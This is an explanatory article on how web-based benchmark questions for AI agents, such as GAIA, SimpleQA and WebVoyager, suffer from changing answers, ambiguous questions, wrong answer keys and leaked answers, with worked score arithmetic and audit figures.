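# Stable answers, unambiguous answers and data contamination in web-based benchmark questions for AI agents

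## Benchmark questions drawn from the web and what they measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Many benchmarks resemble school or university exams in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Since about 2023, researchers have also built benchmarks from the open web. Each of their questions asks for a short fact, such as a number, name or date, which the system has to work out from web pages, often several. Developers quote the scores as evidence that a system is good at research.

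That inference holds only if the question has one correct answer and that answer stays correct after somebody writes it down. The system must also not know the answer already, or copy it from a page where somebody has posted it. When one of these conditions fails, the test still produces a percentage, and nobody can detect the failure from the percentage alone.

The system under test is usually an agent, which is a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that acts in several steps and uses tools. For web questions, the tools are mainly a search engine and a page reader. The agent sends a query, reads the results, opens a page and picks the next query, until it commits to an answer. A benchmark item is a question paired with a reference answer, which the benchmark's creators count as correct. They take it from a particular page or document, called the source of truth.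 Grading compares the agent's answer with the reference answer and doesn't recheck the source of truth, so an agent that gets the facts right loses the point if the reference answer is wrong or out of date.

### Four benchmarks

GAIA (General AI Assistants) is a set of 466 questions, at three levels of difficulty, for testing assistants that browse the web, read files and do some calculation. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues introduced it in *GAIA* (2023). That year, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% and human annotators scored 92%. The gap has since narrowed considerably. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 64.8% on GAIA's public questions, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a top accuracy of 79.2%.

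OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) is a harder search test. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a known fact and added constraints until only that fact fitted. Agents take BrowseComp on the live web. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues object that changing and opaque search services make results hard to reproduce and agents hard to compare fairly.

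The other two benchmarks were not designed as search tests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that test how much a model knows and how well it judges its own knowledge. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) answered without browsing. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, required each question to be "precise, unambiguous, solvable, and non-searchable". Testers nevertheless run both benchmarks with search on, and agents have found leaked HLE answers that way. With search on, SimpleQA in particular tests how well a model looks up facts instead of how many it has stored.

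### Why the answers are short

A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims, and grading it would mean checking every one. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only short questions with a single answer. They acknowledge a limitation of this approach, which is that nobody knows whether a model that gets facts right in short answers also gets them right in a long text.

Short answers are easy to grade. GAIA uses one of the two common methods, near-exact matching. The system is prompted to finish with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, and to leave out units and thousands separators unless the question asks for them. A program then removes small differences in format and checks whether the system's answer is the same as the correct one.

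SimpleQA and HLE instead use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the response with the reference answer. SimpleQA's judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of the goals is graded correct, one that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is graded incorrect, and one that tells the user to look it up is graded not attempted.

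Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with only two of the judge's grades. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions afresh. The judge marked 56 of those answers as incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were correct. An error rate of 1.5% hardly matters for a model that fails half the test, but it can account for a quarter of the apparent mistakes of a very accurate one, and agents are now accurate enough for this to matter.

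In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Recurring patterns included hedged replies and numbers close to the reference answer. For example, one question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer is 200, and one model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The revised benchmark gives an explicit range of acceptable values for numeric answers.

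Both methods grade only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does not grade the route to it, because many routes are legitimate and there is no simple way to mark them. An agent therefore earns the same point whether it finds the right page and reads it properly, uses a number its model memorised in training, or finds a posted answer key. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a wild guess scores no worse than that answer.

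### One question from start to finish

One of GAIA's sample questions at Level 1, the easiest level, asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in patients with acne, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The question gives the period January to May 2018. The reference answer is 90.

The person who wrote it also logged how to solve it, in eight steps:

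1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the top link, nih.gov.
3. Type "h pylori acne" into the site's search box.
4. Click "More" and choose "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the date is January to May 2018.
7. Switch to the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrolment and note the number.

Answering the question took eight minutes and required only a web browser. A second person answered it independently and also got 90. An agent taking the test can use any method, and the scoring program gives it the point if its final answer is 90.

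The question is good but has some small flaws. It appears to be based on a trial by Sohag University. AI Analytics' *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, a copy of the registry data, confirms the enrolment of 90 but says the trial ran from March 2017 to March 2018. The registry entry was last updated in May 2018, so the question's writer may have mistaken the dates of the entry for those of the trial. A careful agent could open the right record, see that the dates don't match, and look for another trial. The wording about acne patients is also slightly imprecise, because the 90 participants include healthy volunteers.

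The number is also easy to find in plain text. Veeva's copy of the record, *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, has "90 patients" on a single page. The writer presumably meant that no page contained both the question and its answer, but that stopped being true when the GAIA paper printed both as an example.

### The instructions to GAIA's question writers

Mialon and colleagues wrote a first batch of questions themselves. They then gave these to paid annotators as examples, with a request for new questions rather than variations, and with these requirements:

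- Base the question on a source of truth, such as Wikipedia or arXiv (a public archive of research papers). For Levels 2 and 3, combining several sources works well.
- Make sure the answer does not exist on the internet in plain text.
- Make sure the answer is a number or at most a few words.
- Make sure the answer does not change with time, and allow for the possibility that the source of truth disappears.
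- Make sure the answer is unambiguous.
- Make the question interesting, in the sense that an assistant able to answer it would be a real help.
- Make sure a human annotator can answer it in a reasonable time.
- Check that the website's robots.txt file, in which site owners state which automated visitors they accept, lets AI assistants in. The authors added this one later.

Several of these requirements concern convenience or usefulness, but three determine whether a point on the test means anything: the answer must not change with time, it must be unambiguous, and it must not already exist online in plain text. An answer that changes or is ambiguous tends to lower scores, because an agent can lose the point for a correct answer. Scores rise when the answer is already online in plain text, because an agent can get the point without doing the research.

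Newer benchmarks have kept these rules. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark related to BrowseComp, requires each question to have a single answer that doesn't change over time and is hard to find with a direct search.

### A simple model of a score

A little arithmetic shows what violations do to a result. Suppose that a share *b* of the items are broken, meaning that the reference answer is wrong, out of date or only one of several defensible answers. Suppose that another share *c* have leaked, so that the agent can remember the answer or copy it. The rest are sound. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy on sound items, *w* its accuracy on broken items and *l* its accuracy on leaked items. The reported score *S* is the weighted average:

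S = (1 − b − c)a + bw + cl

As an illustration, suppose an agent gets 60% of sound items right (a = 0.60) on a test where 5% of items are broken (b = 0.05) and 3% have leaked (c = 0.03). It never matches the reference answer on broken items (w = 0) but does on 95% of leaked ones (l = 0.95). These values are hypothetical but not far-fetched, since Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. The sound items contribute 0.92 × 0.60 = 0.552, the broken items nothing, and the leaked items 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285, so S is about 0.58.

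Although 8% of the items are faulty, the reported score is only two points below the agent's real accuracy, because the broken items lower the score by three points and the leaked items raise it by one. The two errors cancel more closely if the broken items are merely ambiguous, because the agent will then sometimes give the expected answer. With w = 0.30 the score is 0.596, less than half a point from the real accuracy. An error of that size would go unnoticed on a test of 466 questions, where chance alone moves a score of 60% by about two points in either direction (one standard error).

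The same faults don't affect all agents equally. Here is the same test, with w = 0 again, for a weak, a middling and a strong agent:

| Accuracy on sound items | Effect of broken items (points) | Effect of leaked items (points) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.50 | +2.55 | 12.05% |
| 60% | −3.00 | +1.05 | 58.05% |
| 90% | −4.50 | +0.15 | 85.65% |

The weak agent's score is too high and the strong agent's is too low, so the test understates the gap between them. Leaks raise scores most for agents that could not have solved the questions otherwise. Broken items lower scores most for the best agents. With w = 0 and b = 0.05, even a perfect agent cannot score above 95%.

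The model leaves out items that are both broken and leaked, on which an agent that copies the wrong reference answer outscores one that does the research properly.

It also rests on the assumption that broken and leaked items are otherwise as hard as the rest. If they aren't, *a* is not the score the agent would have earned on a clean version of the whole test. The assumption may be false for broken items, because a question with more steps has more places where it can go wrong. In GAIA's validation, 75% of the new Level 1 questions passed, compared with 47% at Level 3. If broken items are more common among the hard questions, they lower an agent's score by less than the formula implies, since it would have missed many of them anyway. If the 60% agent could solve only 30% of the broken items in repaired form, it would lose 1.5 points instead of three.

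## Answers that do not change over time

A question is time-stable if its correct answer stays the same and the evidence for that answer stays available. The second condition is needed because a fact can remain true after the only page that reports it disappears. Changes to the fact, the page that reports it, the search engine's access to that page, or the agent's tools can all cause problems.

### Four things that can change

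A reference answer can become wrong because the fact itself changes. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, includes a question about which country has the largest population, with China as the reference answer. The correct answer is now India, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of outdated answer keys, opens with this example.

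A web page can change even when the underlying fact does not. For example, an editor may remove a table from a Wikipedia article, or an agency may recalculate an old series of figures. Sometimes the site and the reference answer use different definitions. *WebFovea* (2026), which tested a screenshot-reading agent on live websites, mentions a mismatch over global warming potential, a measure of how strongly a gas heats the climate, which has different values over 20 years and over 100. An agent can read such a page correctly and still give a number that the grader rejects.

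Access is a separate problem, since an agent can only use a page that its search engine lists and that the site lets it open. In *Back to Basics* (2026), nine websites with a total of 20 tasks blocked the researchers' network, and bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased. Two labs in different countries can also give their agents noticeably different tests, because some sites change their content by location. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that ESPN's home page shows or hides sports such as ice hockey depending on where the visitor is.

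The tools were the least stable part of GAIA's first evaluation. In 2023 Mialon and colleagues chose plugins for GPT-4 by hand, but plugins often changed or disappeared from the store. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4's official search tool because it could get around paywalls, then brought it back. Mialon and colleagues therefore describe their GPT-4 score as an estimate of what the model could do with stable, well-chosen plugins, and warn that the score would be hard to reproduce.

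These changes make runs from different months hard to compare. If some of a benchmark's items break between January and July, an agent will score lower in July than it would have in January, and a rival tested in January will look better by comparison. *RMSWeb* (2026) runs all its models within the same period, which makes their results comparable with each other but not with those of other studies.

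Questions that depend on many pages, as hard research questions often do, are more likely to become unanswerable. If each page has a yearly chance *p* of losing the evidence, and the pages fail independently, a question that needs *k* pages remains answerable after *t* years with probability (1 − p)^(kt). If *p* were 3%, a one-page question would have a 91% chance of lasting three years, and a five-page question would have a 63% chance.

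### Putting the time into the question

Naming a date in a question can keep its answer from changing. One of GAIA's Level 3 sample questions starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller one, find his NASA astronaut group, and work out which member of that group had spent the least time in space "as of August 2023", excluding anyone who never flew. The reference answer is White, with 5,876 minutes.

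The date matters less here than it seems to. Ed White, who has the least time in space, flew once, in 1965, and died in 1967, and nobody else's total can go down. But the date would be essential for a group of working astronauts, because whoever has the least flight time may well fly again.

GAIA's butterfat question ties the date to a page instead. It shows a pint of ice cream and asks how far the butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The reference answer is +4.6, which stays correct even if the government later changes the standard or somebody rewrites the article. But "in 2020" covers a year of possible edits, so naming a day would be safer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) quotes a GAIA question about the public logs of Wikipedia's Legume page that gives a similarly wide range of dates,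 "In the year 2022, and before December".

Mialon and colleagues also recommend that question writers use trusted pages that are unlikely to disappear soon, such as Wikipedia, arXiv and Papers With Code. Papers With Code, which linked research papers to their software, shut down in 2025.

SimpleQA's writers asked about things that were already complete, so their questions did not need dates. Wei and colleagues give the example of Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. The answer could change with any new season, so the question has to specify a point in the story, such as Season 13. Writers could not fix a changeable question by adding "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought would make the dataset "somewhat contrived". Classifiers built on ChatGPT flagged questions whose answers might change, and a second person judged whether each answer would stay the same.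 Questions that failed this second check were removed. All questions also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023.

SimpleQA's rule has a practical advantage as well as a stylistic one. An agent can answer a question about Season 13 from any decent account of that season, regardless of when it was written, whereas a question with "as of 2023" in it can require the agent to reconstruct what was true at that time. The rule also suits a test that models take without browsing, since a model working from memory cannot open an old version of a page.

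Adding a date to a question, as GAIA does, makes it possible to ask about the many subjects that never reach a natural end, such as running totals, records, prices and legal standards. A benchmark that bans dates has to leave many of these out. Finding out what a page contained three years ago is also real research that an agent with a browser can do. It is probably best to look for a completed event first and add a date only when there isn't one.

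### Where the rule is hard to apply

The answer to a question about a country's economic output in 2019 can still change, because statistical offices revise old figures for years afterwards. Adding "as of 2023" to the question helps only if the agent can find the figure that was current then. Naming the publication, such as the first annual estimate for 2019, is safer. GAIA's question about the *H. pylori* trial has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the trial's organisers can correct its registry entry long after the trial ends.

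WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, included a task to find the current world record for the men's 100 metres. Akkil and colleagues removed it because a model probably knows the answer without looking. The answer could also change, even if the record happened to last a long time. Asking for the record at the end of 2023 would prevent later races from changing the answer, but a later disqualification still could. The writer would have to specify whether the question is about the record officials recognised at the time or the one they recognise now.

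A question can still be answered after a page is deleted if other pages report the same fact. Wei and colleagues kept a SimpleQA question only if its sources included at least two different websites. This requirement was meant to make the answers more reliable, but it also makes a question more likely to remain answerable if one source disappears. A question that asks for a number "as listed on" a particular site ties the answer to that site, even if copies exist elsewhere.

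The most awkward case is a properly dated question about a page whose old version the agent cannot reach. Wikipedia keeps its past versions, so a person can answer the butterfat question in any year by opening the article's history, but an agent can't if its page reader returns only the current article. Most other websites don't publish their old versions, so the agent depends on a web archive having saved the right page at the right time. An agent that can't reach the old version still gets the point if the current page happens to give the same number. Otherwise it loses the point for lack of an archive, however skilled it is at research.

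### Keeping questions whose answers change

Some benchmarks include questions whose answers change, and keep the answers updated. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced the best-known early example, FreshQA, which has 600 questions. Three of its four groups are based on how quickly the answers change. Never-changing answers almost always stay the same, slow-changing ones typically change over several years, and fast-changing ones typically change within a year. The fourth group contains questions with false premises.

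*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) criticises most earlier work for sorting information only into current and outdated, and argues for estimating how often an answer is likely to change. Benchmark maintainers can use that estimate to schedule checks, so that they recheck an answer that changes every few months before each test and one that changes every ten years less often.

Benchmark designers can also replace the questions instead of updating the answers. *OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a Chinese-language benchmark with a time-sensitive part that is renewed every week. A language model writes the new questions from recent news and government documents, and people then review them. Even with this automation, the time-sensitive part makes up only 4% of the 1,267 questions, or about 50.

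Booking tasks have an easier solution. WebVoyager has more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, such as a search for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024, and these became impossible once the dates passed. *Agent-E* (2024) moved the dates forward eight months, which only postponed the problem. Akkil and colleagues instead replaced the dates with formulas, so that the hotel stay always starts 20 days after the test and ends four days later. This also keeps the difficulty constant, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date. Moving dates work for these tasks because people grade the results against written criteria. A factual question with a fixed reference answer can't have a moving date unless a person or program works out the new answer each time.

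Maintaining a benchmark takes effort even when its team tries to avoid time-sensitive tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark whose creators chose tasks that don't depend on the date or on any single website. They still have to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. They have promised to log every change as a new version and archive the old versions so that earlier results remain interpretable.

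Mialon and colleagues estimate that a GAIA question takes annotators two hours to write and validate, so replacing 20 would take about a week's work. A bigger problem may be that scores on the old and new versions are no longer directly comparable, and rerunning an old agent may be impossible if its model or tools are no longer available. Akkil and colleagues suggest formally removing broken tasks from the benchmark and recalculating all past scores without them. This needs no new runs if everybody has published results for each task and not just a total. Freezing the documents along with the answers would avoid the problem, but the agent would no longer be searching the live web.

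### How much web benchmarks have decayed

Jiang and colleagues measured outdated answers in five older collections of factual questions. A language model, with human checks, picked out the questions whose answers can change. A search system then looked up the current answers, and the researchers counted how many reference answers no longer matched. As of 19 July 2025, the share of outdated answers was 24% in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ.

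These shares cover only the time-sensitive questions in each benchmark. They are approximate because human reviewers judged only about 90% of a sample of the search system's answers correct. The rates do not closely follow the benchmarks' ages. Natural Questions and BoolQ both date from 2019 but have the lowest and highest rates, and TruthfulQA (2022) is as outdated as TriviaQA (2017).

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong. The highest rate was 24% of time-sensitive questions, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Overall, the rates were highest for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers infer that outdated answer keys penalize newer models more. But the search system used GPT-4o-mini to extract the "current" answers and Qwen2.5-14B to decide when to keep searching, so these two models may have agreed with it partly because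 they helped produce its answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the search system on nearly every question with an outdated key, a suspiciously high rate for a small model working from memory.

Several counts exist of live-website tasks that have gone out of date, and most cover WebVoyager or Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks with recorded sequences of clicks. *WebCanvas* (2024) checked Mind2Web tasks while building a live version of the benchmark, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked them again for a successor, Online-Mind2Web.

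| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 780 | 96 expired (12%) | *WebCanvas*, 2024 |
| Mind2Web | 650 | 47% invalid, or with an outdated recorded route | Xue and colleagues, 2025 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 55 excluded as outdated and beyond repair with new dates (9%) | *RMSWeb*, 2026 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 107 excluded as impossible, outdated or otherwise unusable (17%) | *Back to Basics*, 2026 |
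| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 20 excluded because their sites blocked the agent (7%) | *Back to Basics*, 2026 |
| WebRetriever | 100 | 13 reference answers outdated or based on another definition; 16 sites unreachable | *WebFovea*, 2026 |

For Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues also counted tasks whose recorded clicks no longer worked, though some of those goals may still have been achievable by another route. The jump from 12% to 47% therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark decayed four times as much in a year. For WebVoyager, *RMSWeb* took its selection of 55 tasks from Browser Use, an earlier web agent whose developers had labelled them impossible. According to Akkil and colleagues, many of those tasks were merely difficult.

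Teams have therefore tested their agents on different versions of WebVoyager. Browser Use reported 89% after removing 55 tasks, Skyvern 85.8% after removing 8, and Convergence 82% after removing 3. OpenAI reported 87% for its agent Operator after removing an undisclosed number. Skyvern also made some of the remaining tasks easier, for example by lowering the required rating for a chocolate chip cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5.

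*Back to Basics* reports that the same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that the researchers kept. This nine-point difference is larger than the gap between Browser Use and Convergence. Removing tasks made almost no difference on Online-Mind2Web, where the agent scored 25.7% on the full set and 26.1% on the reduced one.

These counts cover booking, shopping and navigation tasks as well as factual questions, so the percentages don't apply directly to a benchmark like GAIA. The 13 mismatches in *WebFovea* are more comparable because they concern reference answers. *WebFovea* recommends that benchmark maintainers store a dated screenshot of the evidence with every answer, so that a later auditor can tell whether the page changed or the answer was wrong from the start.

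### GAIA's own forecast

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA "to decay over time" because its answers could end up in training data and the information needed to find them could disappear from the web. They were not very worried about disappearing information, since they had relied on durable evidence and had found the benchmark robust in practice. But they called static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones each year. The dataset's 2025 format update still offered only the 2023 edition.

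In 2025, users in several discussion threads on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, reported wrong answers in GAIA's validation set, the part whose answers are public. In July 2026, *GAIA-Verified*, an independent audit, examined all 165 validation questions and found 27 (16.4%) defective. The auditor corrected the reference answers to nine of these and removed the other 18.

Some of those defects came from the changes that Mialon and colleagues had worried about, including deleted pages, recomputed databases and records filled in later. Others had nothing to do with time. Some questions, read literally, led to a different answer, a few reference answers had been wrong from the start, and two broke GAIA's own formatting rules. The audit attributes most of the defects to outdated sources and question wording combined, so 16.4% is only an upper limit on GAIA's decay.

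If the audit is right, an agent that researched every question properly could not count on scoring more than about 84% against the original answer key.

It seems that nobody has removed questions from GAIA, although published counts differ. Mialon and colleagues count 466, while *GAIA Benchmark*, a Princeton leaderboard page, gives 450. Neither explains the difference, but the most likely reason is rounding. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page describes "more than 450" questions, and the Princeton page repeats much of its wording without the "more than". Hugging Face also lists the dataset at 932 rows, which is consistent with 466 questions because each appears twice, once in the full list and once under its difficulty level.

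### The case against stable questions

AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, includes only questions whose answers don't change over time. Xue and colleagues call this restriction a reasonable compromise because it allows automatic grading, but they object that it rules out any task that needs up-to-date information, which people often use search tools to find.

Some evidence suggests that a benchmark made up entirely of stable questions leaves out a real weakness. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a test of AI search systems on 44 facts that had changed, alongside control questions about facts that had not. On the changed facts, 242 of 1,500 answers (16%) were outdated or wrong. In one run, Google's AI Mode gave Germany's standard rate of value-added tax correctly but said the reduced 7% rate for restaurants had expired at the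 end of 2023, although that rate had been back in force since 1 January 2026. Search Engine World is a trade publication and this is a single test, so the 16% is only a rough indication. Still, the systems did well on the control questions, which are the kind that a stable benchmark contains.

A fact can be recent and still be unlikely to change. The result of last week's election, for example, will normally stay the same, and a model is less likely to have memorised it than an older fact. Questions about such facts, like those in *OmniBench*'s weekly news section, test whether an agent can find new pages, but not whether it notices that a new page has replaced an old one. Failing to notice this led to the wrong answer about restaurant tax.

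Including a date in the question can recover part of that. A writer could ask for the German tax rate on restaurant meals in December 2025 and again in January 2026. Both answers are fixed, and an agent that trusts an old page will get the second one wrong. The question is still easier than the one a customer would ask, because the agent can tell from the date that the rate may have changed. Testing whether an agent checks without that clue requires questions about the present, and someone has to keep their answers up to date. Such questions are better kept in a separate test with its own score, which all agents take in the same week.

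## Questions with exactly one correct answer

A question is ambiguous if competent, careful people can defend different answers. A wrong reference answer is a different fault, where the question has only one defensible answer but the benchmark lists another. Either fault can cause an agent's correct answer to be marked wrong.

### Where the extra answers come from

A question can have more than one correct answer if it doesn't specify the kind of answer required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be correctly answered with either Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin. Wei and colleagues use this example to explain why SimpleQA's question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where".

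A question can also have more than one correct answer if it doesn't specify the precision or units. Both a year and a full date answer a question that begins with "when", so SimpleQA's question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date". Some of their questions about the distance between two cities still didn't specify whether to measure it by road or by air.

A question can also be ambiguous if it depends on a web page but doesn't specify the version. If GAIA's butterfat question had left out "in 2020", readers of the current Wikipedia article and the 2020 version could defend different answers.

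Sometimes a question is clear but sources disagree on the answer. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Rewording the question won't settle which date is right, so the writer has to find a better record, name the source in the question, or drop the question.

Questions with several true answers are the hardest to notice, because the writer's evidence is sound. One SimpleQA question was about the year the Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver, showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the fair showed it in both 2014 and 2015. A writer who finds a page about one of those years has no particular reason to look for the other.

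Mialon and colleagues observe that ambiguities are "rarely obvious to the creator of a question". For both GAIA and SimpleQA, other people therefore answered the questions before publication.

### GAIA's validation

Two new annotators independently answered each of 623 newly written GAIA questions. Both agreed with the question's author on 55% of the questions, one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%.

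Mialon and colleagues counted a question as valid if both annotators matched the author's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. By that rule, 68% of all questions were valid as written, but only 47% of Level 3 questions were. Both annotators matched the author's answer on 55% of questions, so the other 13 points must come from the 27% on which only one did. In about half of those split cases, then, somebody judged that the dissenting annotator had made a mistake.

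The team repaired invalid questions where it could and removed the rest. About 424 of the 623 questions were valid, and the published benchmark has 466. If all 466 came from this batch and the team kept every valid question, it repaired only about 42 of the 199 invalid ones. That would conflict with Mialon and colleagues' statement that most disagreements needed only a simple fix.

The human score of 92% comes from the same exercise and is the share of the validating annotators' answers that were correct, counting only valid questions. Across all 623 questions, their answers matched the question writer's about 68% of the time. Both annotators matched on 55% of the questions, and only one did on another 27%. Excluding the invalid questions accounts for the 24-point difference.

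Excluding questions that neither annotator answered correctly is defensible, because nobody should lose a point for a badly written question. But the rule also excludes good questions that were too hard for both annotators. Every valid question therefore has a correct answer from at least one of the two annotators, so the human score could not have been lower than 50%, however poor the annotators were.

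Agents don't get the same allowance for faulty questions. They are scored on the published test, including the faults that the *GAIA-Verified* audit found, so an agent that scores 85% on the public questions may be a better researcher than the comparison with the human score of 92% suggests.

Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguities probably remain. They see no problem with questions that are ambiguous to "a perfectly logical computer" but clear to humans, because they want AI systems to share human preferences. This is reasonable when almost any reader would understand the question the same way, but less convincing when the "human" reading is that of a small group, and GAIA's annotators all lived in the United States.

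### SimpleQA's quality control

While writers were drafting questions for SimpleQA, ChatGPT-based classifiers checked them for missing units, multiple answers and answers that might change, and sent suspect questions back for revision. A second person then answered each question without seeing the writer's answer and judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second person had doubts. The two people's combined sources also had to include at least two website domains.

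The third person, who answered 1,000 of the questions afresh, agreed with the reference answer on 94.4%, according to the automatic grader. Apart from the grader's own 15 mistakes, that left 41 disagreements:

- In 7 cases the third person had answered incompletely, for example with only a year when the question asked for a month and year.
- In 6 cases the third person had contradicted the very source they cited.
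- The remaining 28 cases revealed real problems with the question or its reference answer.

The estimated error rate of about 3% comes from this check. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2% to 4%. Wei and colleagues assume that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, and they examined only the questions where the answers disagreed. If the third person made the same mistake as the first two, the question counted as sound. So 3% is better read as a minimum.

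### The clean-up of SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make SimpleQA Verified. A reader who sees only those two numbers might conclude that three quarters of the original was bad. In fact they removed most questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. They also recorded how Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory, scored after each step:

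| Step | Reason | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | Duplication | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove very similar questions | Duplication | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI use | Publishers' wishes | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Even out topics and answer types | Balance | 1,218 | 54.0 |
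| Reconcile conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | Correctness | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Reconcile conflicting sources, numeric answers | Correctness | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add accepted ranges to numeric answers | Grading | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models get right | Difficulty | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score is an F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 score is almost the same as its accuracy on all questions.

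The original had many duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. But removing 3,108 questions to reduce duplication, respect publishers' wishes and balance the set never moved the score by more than about a point. Removing just 145 questions with conflicting sources raised it by 2.5 points, and the accepted ranges added another 1.9. Haas and colleagues then kept only the hardest 1,000 questions, which lowered the score to 55.6. That is half a point from the original score, so comparing the two totals doesn't reveal that the answer key had improved.

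The table also allows a rough estimate of how well a good model scores on ambiguous questions. If Gemini scored 54.0% on 1,218 questions and 56.1% on the 1,117 that remained after the first correctness step, about 31 of its answers to the 101 removed questions had been marked correct. The true number may be higher, because Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers at this step, which would account for part of the rise.

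The 145 removals are 12% of the 1,218 questions, or four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. The two figures don't measure the same thing. When Haas and colleagues chose between duplicates, they preferred questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and such questions are more likely to have faulty reference answers. They also used search-equipped models to look for conflicting sources, which turns up disagreements that a single person answering a question would miss. The real error rate for all of SimpleQA is probably between the two figures.

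### Answers that are nearly right

SimpleQA's original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure in the reference answer. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model that answered 8,333 was wrong under this rule. Haas and colleagues accept any answer from 8,199 to 8,365.

The width of the range depends on the number. Counts up to 50 and quantities with a fixed value must match exactly. Numbers from 51 to about 10,000 generally get a margin of 1%, and larger ones get 5%. These margins seem to have changed about 20 of Gemini's answers (1.9% of 1,073) from wrong to right.

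Ranges make grading more consistent, but they can hide real differences between answers. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578 and the range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model can be off by 100,000 visitors and still get the point. Another asks for the length of the Cape Town Cycle Tour in 1989. The reference answer is 105 km, but the range also allows the answer that the organisers had shortened the race to 103 km because of the heat, although at most one of the two can be correct.

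Names raise the same problem. Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested a new search agent on BrowseComp and reviewed eight reference answers that had caused trouble in grading (*Bathys*, 2026). Two were misspelled: "Arumah Oteh" for Arunma Oteh, and "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato. Most of the others were variants, such as a fuller name for the same building. An LLM judge accepted all of these, but a near-exact matching program like GAIA's would reject the correct spelling of Oteh's name.

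GAIA specifies the answer's format in the question so that only one form is correct. One question asks where a set of Vietnamese moth specimens ended up and adds, "Just give me the city name without abbreviations." The reference answer is "Saint Petersburg", but the catalogue that contains the answer spells it "St. Petersburg", so an agent that copies the name from the page would fail. The instruction makes the question fair, but the test then also measures attention to formatting.

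Lenient grading risks giving a model credit for listing several candidates when one happens to be right. Haas and colleagues tell their judge to accept a hedged response only if it eventually commits to one candidate. Otherwise the response counts as not attempted.

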